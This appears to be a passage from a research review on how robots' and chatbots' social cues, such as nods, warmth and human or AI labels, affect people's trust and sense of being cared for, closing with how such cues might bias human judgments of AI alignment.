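Changes in general style or visible features had less effect. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), eight versions of a chatbot differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning, but people's trust in them did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.06). For *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post on the site. The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without an explanation of its output. Mao and colleagues measured benevolence, meaning whether the assistant seemed attentive to the user's interests, separately from ability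 and integrity. Neither the number of functions nor the explanation reliably affected any of these measures. People who thought the assistant more humanlike also found it more benevolent, but this is a correlation, and seeming kind could equally make a program seem more human.

Unprompted messages from a program are perhaps the most promising of these cues, but the evidence is weak. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports that people rated a program that took the initiative in conversation fairly high for empathy. Those ratings alone can't show whether taking the initiative made a difference, because people might have rated the same program just as high if it had waited for them to begin. An unprompted message from a friend usually means they were thinking of you, but a program may send one because a timer has run out.

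## How large and how reliable are the effects?

Students found the desk robot Travis far more responsive when it nodded and displayed kind words (*d* = 1.79), but in other experiments well-timed nods made people feel hardly any closer to a robot. A meta-analysis can show what is typical because it averages the results of many studies, giving larger ones more weight. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) reports two, one on trust in robots and one on social presence, the sense of being with another. It covers 39 articles from searches up to May 2020 and counts chatbots and animated characters as robots.

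### The average effect

The studies compared a more humanlike or lifelike version of a machine with a more mechanical one. Across 44 comparisons with a total sample of 4,147, social cues raised trust, with an average *r* of 0.14 to 0.17. Across 25 comparisons with a total sample of 2,498, they raised social presence, with an average *r* of 0.17 to 0.18. The averages are ranges because some studies reported only that a result was not significant. Counting those results as zero gives the lower figure, and leaving them out gives the higher one. The table gives the averages for each kind of cue, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

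| Cue | Effect on trust (*r*) | Effect on social presence (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 0.20–0.31 (8) | 0.24–0.30 (4) |
| Face, including gaze | 0.17–0.28 (6) | 0.69 (1) |
| Language | 0.22 (7) | 0.12 (5) |
| Voice | 0.13 (8) | 0.16 (7) |
| Appearance | 0.10–0.12 (13) | 0.07–0.08 (4) |
| Other, such as touch | 0.08–0.34 (2) | 0.45 (4) |
| All cues | 0.14–0.17 (44) | 0.17–0.18 (25) |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. Its square is about 0.02, so the presence of a cue accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust. For two groups of equal size, it converts to *d* like this:

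*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²) = 0.28 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.28

With a *d* of 0.28, if we randomly picked one person who met the robot with the cue and one who met the other version, the first would trust the robot more about 58 times in 100.

The largest figure in the table, 0.69 for the effect of facial cues on social presence, is also one of the least certain. It comes from a single comparison, in which 24 people judged a robot with and without gaze. In the same comparison, gaze had no significant effect on trust.

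Small samples are a wider problem for the results on social presence. None of the ten comparisons with more than 100 people found a correlation above 0.19. Of the eight comparisons with fewer than 50 people that gave an exact result, seven found a correlation above 0.35. This pattern would be expected if small studies tend to be published only when their results are striking. Xu and colleagues calculated that it would take 4,066 unpublished null results to cancel the overall effect. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could still have exaggerated it.

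Neither meta-analysis covers whether people felt cared for, so these averages are also weak evidence about goodwill. Xu and colleagues define trust as perceived competence or reliability, and several of the stronger results fit that definition better than they fit warmth. In one experiment with 156 people, smooth rather than shaky movement raised trust by about 0.41, while a gaze that followed movement had no significant effect. In another, people trusted a robot more when it made no errors (about 0.33), and warm wording had a weaker effect (0.15).

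Larger and more recent experiments with chatbots have also found small effects. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of an AI adviser that differed in picture, name and writing style. These differences explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found the adviser, and writing style had the largest effect.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with a language model for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally, varied the speed of its replies, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, and sent it more messages (*d* = 0.25). But in a game with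 real incentives, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to each version (*d* = 0.002). A sample this large would probably have revealed even a small effect on trust.

By contrast, in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's experiment, people sent nearly twice as much money to an AI described as well-meaning as to one described as self-interested. A friendly manner may be much less persuasive than an explicit statement that a machine is well-meaning.

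### Why some experiments find much more

The *d* of 1.79 for Travis is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67, or 44% of the variation in perceived responsiveness. The average of 2% is for trust, and the two figures are compatible because someone can feel understood by a robot and still doubt its abilities.

The difference was also larger because the comparison robot didn't move. An experiment with a motionless control measures the benefit of a friendly movement plus the penalty for doing nothing.

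Combining cues can turn several small effects into a larger one. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a humanlike design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points, a sociable manner alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39, almost exactly the sum. A robot that nods, sways and offers sympathy may therefore have a large effect even if each behaviour has only a small one.

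Hidden operators could also inflate results, because a person can choose more fitting replies than most programs can. Some evidence suggests that any such inflation is small. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined 146 studies that compared a machine with a human partner who performed equally well. On qualities such as rapport and empathy, machines with a hidden operator scored 0.12 higher than human partners, and autonomous machines scored 0.02 higher, measured in Hedges' *g* (*d* with a correction for small samples). Neither difference was significant, but only four of the studies used autonomous machines.

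Whether people met the machine mattered far more. Those who only read about a partner and imagined the encounter rated the machine 0.71 lower than the human, so people may judge machines in general more harshly than a particular machine they have met.

Many experiments recruit students, but this may not exaggerate the effects. In the meta-analysis by Xu and colleagues, cues affected trust less in university samples than in others. The questions participants answer are probably a bigger problem. Someone who meets a nodding robot and a still one, and then has to say which listened better, can easily guess which answer the experimenter hopes to hear.

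### Which results hold up?

An experiment needs about 200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.28. Most of the robot experiments described earlier had far fewer. If their true effects are close to the average, many of them would miss the effect, and those that detected it would tend to overestimate its size.

The classic result about politeness to computers came from a very small experiment that Nass and his colleagues published in 1994. A computer taught people some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. People then rated the computer. The ten who did this on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while the ten who used an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, which implies a *d* of about 1.6.

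Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people, and both groups gave an average of 5.7 (*d* = −0.03). Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But the original study may have overestimated the effect, in which case people's responses have not changed since 1994. With these sample sizes, the margin of error for *d* is about ±0.34, so there could still be a small politeness effect, similar to the average effect of social cues. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite to both machines.

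An earlier attempt to repeat a different classic result failed as well. Psychologists had found that people did more favours for a computer that had helped them. *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) tested this by having a computer give students either useful or useless advice about surviving in a desert. The computer then asked them to rank colours by brightness to improve its database, for as long as they liked. Among the 54 students analysed, the computer's helpfulness had no significant effect on how many rankings they did. The researchers had excluded another seven students for doing an unusually large number, which is risky because the number of rankings was the measure of generosity.

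Other repetitions have succeeded. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a phone as friendlier and more competent if they had already interacted with it. Both experiments with Travis found large effects on perceived responsiveness, and people preferred the gaze-following iCub robot both on a screen and in person. But the original research groups ran those repetitions, so the results are weaker evidence than a success by independent researchers would be.

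Heyselaar argues that novelty explains the mixed record, because people responded socially to voice assistants and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This explanation is hard to test after the fact. Robots would have to count as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021, although most people had still never owned one by then.

### On a screen and in the room

In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) tested whether a robot's behaviour or its description makes people see a mind in it. Online, 77 people saw a picture of the humanoid robot Nao with one of two descriptions. Those who read the description meant to suggest a mind rated the robot higher on capacities such as feeling and planning (*d* = 0.76). About 60 others watched videos of Nao playing a puzzle game. A sociable version, which waved, nodded, looked at its partner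 and said it enjoyed the game, also got higher ratings than a plain one (*d* = 0.82).

The researchers then had 99 students play the game with a real Nao for about 25 minutes in total, and neither the description nor the behaviour had a significant effect. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that any single influence has less effect in a real encounter because people have so much other information to draw on.

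This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The published averages imply a *d* of about 0.24 for both the description and the behaviour in the physical experiment. That is close to the average in the meta-analysis on trust, but the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. Wallkötter and colleagues also compared the online and physical results directly and found no significant differences either (*p* = 0.069 for the description and 0.107 for the behaviour). The online effects may have been overestimated, since one of those experiments excluded 170 of its 232 participants for failing attention checks.

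Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for trust, with cues having more effect when the robot was physically present. This was a comparison between different studies, so something else about those with physical robots could explain the result. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that had tested the same kind of robot both in the room and on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in how humanlike or socially present the robot seemed, or in how engaged people were. The results varied so much that a moderate difference is still possible in some settings. These studies also concern people's overall response to a robot, which could be the same in person and virtually even if a nod had more effect in one of the two.

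### Looks and behaviour

Appearance has the smallest average effect in both of Xu and colleagues' meta-analyses. But in Grynszpan and colleagues' experiment, an animated man's face mattered more than whether he followed the participant's gaze. Abubshait and Wiese also found in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine* (2017) that appearance can matter more, at least for some judgements.

Researchers blended photographs of a man and a robot into two faces, one 80% human and the other 20% human. Sixty-three students identified letters that appeared to the left or right of each face just after it glanced to one side. The face glanced toward the letter 80% of the time for half of the students and 50% of the time for the rest.

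Before they began, students rated how much each face seemed to have a mind on an eight-point scale, giving the more human face 6.18 and the other 3.14. The reliability of the glances made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did affect how strongly students followed the glances. Students responded more slowly when a face looked the wrong way than when it looked the right way, by 26 milliseconds if its glances were usually reliable and 15 milliseconds if they were random. The face's appearance did not significantly affect this delay.

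So looks affected what people said about the face, while behaviour affected what they did. However, the design made an effect of looks easier to detect, because each student saw both faces but only one level of reliability. Abubshait and Wiese point out that the question about minds may really have measured how human each face looked.

Resemblance could also explain why machines often seem less likeable than people. In the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, machines were 0.54 less likeable than human partners when the two looked different, but only 0.06 less likeable when they looked alike, a difference that was not significant. Perhaps appearance mostly determines what people expect of a machine before it acts, and matters less once they can judge its behaviour.

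### Do the effects fade?

In Abubshait and Wiese's experiment, the gap between the two faces shrank by nearly half within 30 minutes. The more human face's score fell to 5.29, while the more robotic one's rose to 3.63. The researchers suspect that the more human face disappointed people because its eyes moved mechanically.

Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot several times over three weeks. With each conversation, they found it less likeable and less believable, and felt less intimate with it. In other studies Heyselaar cites, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks.

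Other studies suggest that the effects can last. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt slightly closer to a language model after each session. After a month with Laura, users of the caring version still agreed more strongly than other users that she cared about them.

These findings may be compatible. People could tire of a chatbot while still preferring a kind version to a cold one, and the three-week chatbot study tracked only their overall enthusiasm. The Laura experiment is better evidence about whether the effect of caring behaviour lasts, because it had a comparison group. But Bickmore and Picard published it in 2004, when a computer that asked about someone's day was much more unusual.

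More recently, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries who had just talked to a chatbot. Those who had used AI more in the past did not find the chatbot significantly more or less humanlike. This suggests that experience alone doesn't stop people from seeing human qualities in a machine, although people who see such qualities may also be more inclined to use AI.

### Who responds most?

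In Xu and colleagues' meta-analysis, cues affected trust more in studies with a higher proportion of women. This doesn't show that individual women respond more strongly, because studies that recruit more women may differ in other ways. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Zhou and colleagues found no robust pattern in how participants' characteristics affected the gap between their responses to machines and to humans.

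Personality has not been a reliable predictor either. Gerritsen and colleagues expected agreeable people to do more favours for a helpful computer, but agreeable people did fewer (*r* = −0.42). Only 24 students had used the helpful version, so this result could easily be due to chance.

Differences between countries look larger. In the second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Brazilians who used a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in AI and were more inclined to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who used a version with a humanlike design but no extra warmth reported less of both. However, each version had only about 100 users per country. Six outcomes for three versions in six countries also made 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant by chance alone.

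Little evidence supports the common expectation that children, older adults and lonely people are the most susceptible. Young children preferred to ask an attentive robot for information. But Italian preschoolers did not infer what a robot wanted from where it looked, although adults in a similar experiment did. In the ten-country survey, how humanlike people found the chatbot rose with age until roughly 50, then fell.

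Schimmelpfennig and colleagues name all three groups as priorities for future research. Lonely people may have more reason to want a machine's concern to be real, but they may also be quicker to notice when it is not. Participants in the studies that Zhou and colleagues combined were about 29 years old on average, so the existing average effects are a poor guide to how a widowed pensioner would respond to a companion robot.

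## Do people believe it, or only act as if they did?

Two people can give a robot the same high rating for different reasons. One may think it is really concerned about her, while the other is treating it much as he would treat a puppet. Average effects don't distinguish between these cases, because a rating doesn't record the state of mind behind it.

### Habit, pretence and belief

According to the automatic-response account, people treat machines socially out of habit, even though they know they are machines. Nass and Moon based their version on the psychologist Langer's work on mindless behaviour. In one of their examples, which involved no conversation, people thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. Presumably few of them believed a television could have expertise. Nass and Moon concluded that neither anthropomorphism nor deliberate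 social behaviour could explain such results.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue instead that people knowingly play along. On this depiction account, people see a robot's machinery, take it to represent a character, and pretend to interact with that character. They can similarly see a hand puppet as cloth, as cloth that represents a frog, or as the frog in the story. If the robot's finger breaks off, the same person can feel sorry for the character and wonder who will repair the machine.

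On the belief account, some people come to believe that the machine itself cares about them. Not everyone need believe this, and people may believe it only partly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake called the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot. Users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

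The table shows what each account would lead us to expect.

| Situation | Automatic response | Depiction | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person has no time to reflect | They respond more strongly | They may not bother to play along | Little changes |
| They learn that a machine wrote a kind message | They respond much as before | They can still enjoy it, as people enjoy fiction | They feel less cared for if they doubt that machines can care |
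| Someone asks whether the machine really cares | They say no | They say yes in play and no in earnest | They say yes in earnest |
| They will lose money if they misjudge the machine | They ignore its friendliness, given time to think | They ignore its friendliness | They rely on its friendliness |

### A robot that says "Cheers"

Clark and Fischer illustrate their account with a conversation between Smooth, an English-speaking robot that drives around serving water, and three Danish adults they call Arne, Beth and Carl. Arne looked behind the robot and told the others in Danish what it was carrying. Carl stood back and watched it out of the corner of his eye. Beth took a glass, and when Smooth said "Cheers!", she lifted it, said "Cheers" and laughed. She then tilted her head towards the two men and spoke Danish, which Clark and Fischer say would be very impolite in front of a real person.

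The men's reactions count against Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone responds socially to media. Beth's behaviour looks like pretence, because she went in and out of it within seconds and ignored that Smooth had no arms to raise a glass with. But habit could also explain it, since many people return a toast before thinking about who proposed it. The three adults were also watching each other, so Beth may have been joking for her companions.

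Some studies suggest that people respond socially to machines out of habit rather than belief. *Anthropomorphism of computers* tested a health website with and without a humanlike character, and with more or less interactivity. It found evidence that people evaluated the site in human terms mindlessly, without consciously thinking of it as human. In the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, people reported how they responded to technologies ranging from books to smart speakers. Mindless responding explained their social responses better than mindful responding did. However, the two were highly correlated, so these reports may not separate them well.

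Another experiment is harder to classify. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, people confided more in Sam, a chatbot introduced as human, than in one introduced as a chatbot. They also found Sam more comforting and more capable of feeling, although most suspected that both were chatbots. One of the researchers concludes that belief did not drive the effect. This fits the automatic-response account, but the participants may also have been playing along with the introduction. Most also only suspected that Sam was a chatbot, and someone who sees a one-in-five chance that a person is reading has some reason to write as if a person were.

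### Kind words labelled human or AI

Researchers can test whether people care who wrote a kind message by changing only what they say about its author. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a complex situation they were facing. Each person later received a reply from either another participant or the chatbot Bing Chat. The researchers told some people that a human had written it and others that Bing Chat had, whether or not this was true.

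The averages below come from *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course that reanalysed the data from 455 people. The ratings go up to 7, and the feeling-heard score includes an item about feeling cared for.

| Rating | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Written by AI | Written by a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.13 | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.17 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.44 | 5.75 | 5.92 | 5.24 |
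| Responder understood me | 5.09 | 5.80 | 5.79 | 5.07 |
| Connection to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 | 4.71 | 4.07 |

People felt less heard when they thought the reply came from an AI, by 0.68 points (*d* = 0.49). Yet they felt more heard by the replies that an AI had actually written, by 0.57 points. The label lowered the ratings by about the same amount whoever the real author was, so we can add the two effects to compare an honestly labelled AI reply with an honestly labelled human one:

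0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11

The chatbot's better writing therefore almost made up for the label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) likewise reports that people in this experiment felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were accurate.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people in total. An AI wrote every reply, and only the label (human or AI) varied. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them.

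In the first of these studies, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. The label made a difference of *d* = 0.34. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a different language model and found a *d* of 0.47 among 272 people. The replication is useful support from outside the original group, although Zhao excluded 66 of the 348 people recruited because they failed an attention check.

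Rubin and colleagues found that the loss came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Zhao asked separately about understanding, sharing feelings and caring. The label clearly lowered ratings of sharing and caring, but its effect on understanding was smaller and not significant (*p* = 0.078). Yin, Jia and Wakslak's data show a similar pattern, with a *d* of about 0.56 for connection and 0.22 for accuracy. If people simply disliked anything made by AI, we would expect these losses to be more alike.

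### What the loss and the remaining benefit mean

People apparently want more from a kind message than its wording. They seem willing to believe that a program has understood their situation, but less willing to believe that it cares what happens to them. This makes sense if they treat the message as evidence of someone's concern, because learning that a machine wrote it weakens that evidence.

This counts against a simple version of the automatic-response account, in which kind words work equally well wherever they come from. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, since people could respond to machines by habit and still respond more strongly to humans. It also doesn't show whether people believe the machine cares or only pretend it does. A reader who thinks a person wrote the message has no need to pretend, so the depiction account is also consistent with the message having less effect when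 it is labelled as a machine's.

People who thought they were reading an AI's reply still rated how heard they felt at 5.13 out of 7 on average, well above the middle of the scale. So people can feel heard without believing that a human wrote the message. But because everyone received a reply, the experiment can't show how much better these people felt than they would have without one.

This also doesn't prove that people can feel heard without believing that the machine cares. The label told them only that the author was a machine, and some may have thought that Bing Chat did care. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) write that people see AI as unable to truly feel or care. If so, most readers of the labelled messages probably felt heard without believing that anybody was concerned about them, like some of Laura's users.

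When Rubin and colleagues told people that a human had written the reply, those who suspected that AI had helped found it less empathetic. The researchers attribute this to the suspicion, but a bland reply could also make people suspect AI. In Zhao's smaller replication, suspicion made no significant difference.

### Which source do people choose?

People rate a message after reading it, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people choose beforehand between a human and an AI, which were always labelled truthfully. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as finding that their father had died, and then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each.

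People chose the human in 57 to 62% of cases, depending on the study, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard. When the replies were about their own situations, the difference was 0.26 points out of 7, compared with about 0.8 to 0.9 points in the two studies where undergraduate research assistants wrote all the human replies.

In the study of real situations, fewer than half of participants (48%) mostly chose the human, while 26% mostly chose the AI and 26% split their choices evenly. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that people may avoid AI in general, including for ordinary advice. Participants gave up nothing by choosing either one, so even a slight preference could have decided their choice.

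Willingness to wait is a better test, because waiting is inconvenient. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that people in Rubin and colleagues' research preferred a slow human reply to a fast one from an AI. This suggests that they value human attention in itself. They could prefer the human reply even if they thought the AI cared, just as someone may prefer a visit from a sister to one from an equally kind stranger.

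Wenger and colleagues also asked people how much effort had gone into each reply. In all four studies, people thought the AI had put in more. Some may have believed that a chatbot tries hard. The researchers point out that others may have answered as if the AI were human, because the question hardly makes sense otherwise. The same uncertainty applies when people are asked whether a machine cares.

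### Do people think that machines have feelings?

Surveys of how people perceive minds usually distinguish experience, such as feeling pain or joy, from agency, such as planning or self-control. In a 2007 survey that Clark and Fischer describe, people rated a robot low on experience and moderate on agency. This was long before anyone could have an extended conversation with a chatbot.

People's answers can also change with a machine's behaviour, as they did when a chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. Culture also seems to matter. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues on animism, the belief that things have life or spirit. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more thought to robots but not more emotion, while the pattern was reversed among Western participants.

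Even a good survey of whether people think machines are conscious would not settle whether they think machines care. Someone who thinks caring is a disposition rather than a feeling could sincerely believe that a chatbot cares while denying that it feels anything.

Zhao describes earlier research on users of Character.AI, a companion app that offers chatbots as friends or partners, but the findings concern what users get from the app rather than what they believe about it. Users said that companions could give emotional support and reduce loneliness, yet using them was associated with lower well-being. That is a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Long-term use doesn't show belief either, because people can return to the same character every day for years, as viewers of soap operas do, without thinking that the character knows them.

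Children are practised at pretending, so what they say about a robot may not show what they believe. Clark and Fischer cite evidence that children who engage in more role play are more willing to attribute human qualities to animals and robots. These children may be answering the researcher's questions in play, calling a robot sad as they would a doll. Or imagining minds may make them more willing to believe that a robot really has one.

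The Italian preschoolers provide more direct evidence, because they had to work out what a robot wanted from where it looked instead of describing its feelings. They did not infer a preference, so they do not seem to have believed, at least from this cue, that the robot wanted anything. A robot that spoke kindly to them might have been more convincing.

### Why "in its own way" is ambiguous

People can honestly give the same answer to a questionnaire and mean different things by it. Suppose three people give 6 out of 7 to the statement that a chatbot "cares about me in its own way". One has just had a pleasant conversation and agrees without thinking much about it. Another means that the character she has been talking to is caring, just as she would say that Hamlet loves his father. The third thinks the program would be troubled if he came to harm.

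The words "in its own way" add to the problem, as the similar phrase did in the questionnaire about Laura. Some people may be thinking of the company behind the chatbot. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) asked whether people who treat a computer socially are responding to the machine or to an unseen programmer. A user who believes that conscientious designers built the chatbot could agree that it cares without believing that the software itself does.

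Dropping the phrase would help only a little, since people can also play along when they answer a plain question. An interviewer could ask whether the chatbot really cares or only seems to, and what would be different if it didn't care. The answers would reveal more than a rating, but the questions may push people towards whatever sounds sensible. Someone who privately believes that a chatbot loves her may not want to tell a researcher.

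### Measures with something at stake

Behaviour can reveal a belief that people don't state if the behaviour makes sense only for someone who holds that belief. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. People played repeatedly with a human or a program, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which it was. The programs were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with a program.

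Whether people cooperate with a machine depends both on whether they expect it to cooperate and on whether they feel obliged to do the same. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may have the expectation but feel less of the obligation. Someone who betrays a program may therefore still fully expect it to cooperate. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask players to predict the program's next move as well as make their own.

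How much money people entrust to a machine comes closer to measuring whether they believe it means them well. In the game in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people did not entrust more money to a chatbot with a humanlike manner. This is some evidence that friendly cues can change how people describe a machine without changing what they expect from it. However, a short chat about a topic such as food gave people little reason to think that the chatbot cared about their money.

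Researchers can also change the belief directly. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* mentions a study in which researchers led people to believe that an AI had a caring motive, a manipulative one or none. Repeating this with a minimal cue, such as a nod or a sympathetic phrase, would show whether the cue still comforts people who think the motive is manipulative. If it does, the comfort is probably automatic rather than a result of pretence, because it is hard to enjoy playing along with something you think is trying to exploit you.

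Bets could measure belief more precisely. Imagine an assistant that helps people choose a phone contract and whose owner earns a commission on the expensive one. Researchers could offer users a ticket that pays £10 if the assistant recommends the cheaper contract to the next customer it would suit. For someone who is neither attracted to risk nor put off by it, the highest acceptable price reveals how likely they think this is:

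probability = highest price ÷ £10

Suppose a plain assistant and a friendly one have the same record of recommendations, but users will pay up to £5 for the ticket after talking to the plain one and up to £7 after talking to the friendly one. The friendly manner has then raised users' estimate of the chance of honest advice from 50% to 70%. If it raises only the questionnaire ratings, users probably felt the warmth but did not believe in it.

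Charging people to talk to the friendly assistant would be less useful, because people also pay to see films they know are fictional. The bet measures how people expect the assistant to behave, but not why they expect it. A user might expect honest advice because the law requires it, or because the company wants to protect its reputation. Researchers could therefore tell users that no rule applies and that nobody will check the advice. Someone who still bets that the friendly assistant will give honest advice against its owner's interests has probably come to believe that it is on the customer's side.

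## Do these cues distort judgments of alignment?

A user who expects a friendly assistant to give honest advice is judging its alignment, even if she wouldn't use that word. She is predicting that it will act in her interests when its owner would gain from something else. If its friendly manner makes her more confident in that prediction, it has affected her judgment, but whether it has distorted her judgment depends on whether friendly assistants give honest advice more often.

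A cue distorts judgment when it changes people's ratings of a system's goals or honesty more than is justified by how well the cue predicts what the system does (its cue validity). For example, someone who trusts a smiling doctor slightly more is making no mistake if smiling doctors are slightly more careful. To show distortion, researchers need to know both how strongly people respond to a cue and how valid it is. Most experiments on nods, leaning and kind words measured only how people responded.

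### How far should a kind phrase move anyone?

A worked example with invented numbers shows what "warrants" means here. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a new system is well-meaning. The system then says it is worried about her. She believes that 60% of well-meaning systems would say this and 20% of the others, so the remark is three times likelier from a well-meaning one. Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

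odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the cue if well-meaning ÷ chance of the cue if not)

Her odds go from 1 to 1 × 3 = 3, or three to one, which is a probability of 75%.

Suppose that developers have trained every system to express worry, so that good and bad systems do so equally often. The ratio is then 1, and her belief should stay at 50%. If she still moves to 75%, she has overshot by 25 points. If the true ratio is 1.5, the remark is some evidence, but it should raise her belief only to 60%.

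Repetition can make the error much larger. If she treats a second kind remark as fresh evidence, she triples her odds again and reaches 90%. After five remarks treated this way, her odds are 243 to one, or 99.6%. But a single line in the system's instructions could have produced all five. If so, she learns almost nothing new from the last four.

### When the friendlier system wins

Small distortions matter most when people compare systems that are nearly as good as each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters try to score alignment but add 0.4 points for each point of warmth:

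rating = alignment + 0.4 × warmth

Suppose a system's score is its alignment plus 0.4 times its warmth. A system with an alignment of 6.0 and a warmth of 3 scores 7.2, while one with an alignment of 5.5 and a warmth of 5 scores 7.5. The less aligned system ranks higher whenever the weight on warmth is above 0.25, which is the alignment gap of 0.5 divided by the warmth gap of 2.

If raters share a bias towards the friendlier system, hiring more of them makes the wrong result more likely, because averaging removes random disagreement but not errors the raters share. Suppose individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 2. The friendlier system comes out ahead about 54% of the time with one rater for each system, about 86% of the time with 100 raters for each, and almost always with 1,000.

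A weight of 0.4 may be too high. In Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot experiment, warmer prompts raised trust by only about 0.21 points for each point of perceived warmth. With a weight of 0.21, the better-aligned system in the example would stay slightly ahead, 6.63 to 6.55. The weight probably depends on the cue, since prompts for affective empathy did not reliably raise trust. It could also differ when people are asked about alignment instead of trust.

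The formula also assumes that raters judge alignment accurately. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people judged machine translations with the original text beside them. Some translations were meant to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised others to keep more of the original. People rated the revised versions of simple stories higher. They showed no reliable preference between the versions of difficult literary and philosophical prose, although the revised ones kept more of the original there too.

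The translations contained no added social cues, so this experiment did not test the effect of warmth. It does suggest that ratings follow conduct less closely when conduct is hard to check. If raters in the invented example registered only half of each system's alignment, the friendlier system would be rated higher, at 3.80 to 3.63, even with a weight of 0.21.

### A robot that crosses its arms

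The clearest experimental case of a misleading cue involves gestures that lower trust. In a 2012 study, 43 pairs of students who were strangers talked for five minutes, face to face or by typed chat. Each student then had four tokens to keep or give away. A token was worth $1 if kept and $2 to the partner if given away, so a pair earned the most if both students gave everything, but each student always earned more by keeping more.

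The students also guessed how much their partner would give. Those who had talked face to face guessed about 37% more accurately (*p* = 0.05), so something in their partner's look or voice seems to have helped. The researchers counted 12 kinds of gesture on video. Students who more often touched their face, touched their hands, crossed their arms and leaned away gave fewer tokens (*p* = 0.03). None of these four gestures reliably predicted giving on its own.

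This is fairly weak evidence that the gestures are valid cues even in people. The researchers chose these four gestures from 12 partly by checking which ones went with low giving among the same students. With 495 possible sets of four, some set would probably have looked predictive by chance.

They then tested the four gestures on new people with Nexi, a humanoid robot controlled by hidden operators. Sixty-four people each talked to Nexi for ten minutes before playing the token game with it. For 31 of them, the robot made the four gestures in place of some of its ordinary ones. These 31 trusted Nexi less than the others did, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. People who trusted it less expected fewer tokens from it and gave it fewer.

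The researchers had assigned the gestures at random, so a crossed arm was no evidence of how Nexi would play. Seeing the gestures still lowered participants' trust, which fits the definition of a distortion. That trust concerned how the robot would treat them when it could gain by being selfish, which is much closer to alignment than whether they liked it. The gestures had no significant effect on liking, so a general halo effect does not explain the result.

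The participants were not foolish, since they could not know that the gestures were random. Their caution would have been sensible if designers normally gave such gestures only to selfish robots. The experiment also provides little evidence about cues that raise trust. The researchers suggest that nodding and leaning forward might be informative where people expect to be cheated, but they did not test this. People may react more to discouraging movements, as they did when a ball rolled away from them or a door shut.

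### The same verdict in a friendlier voice

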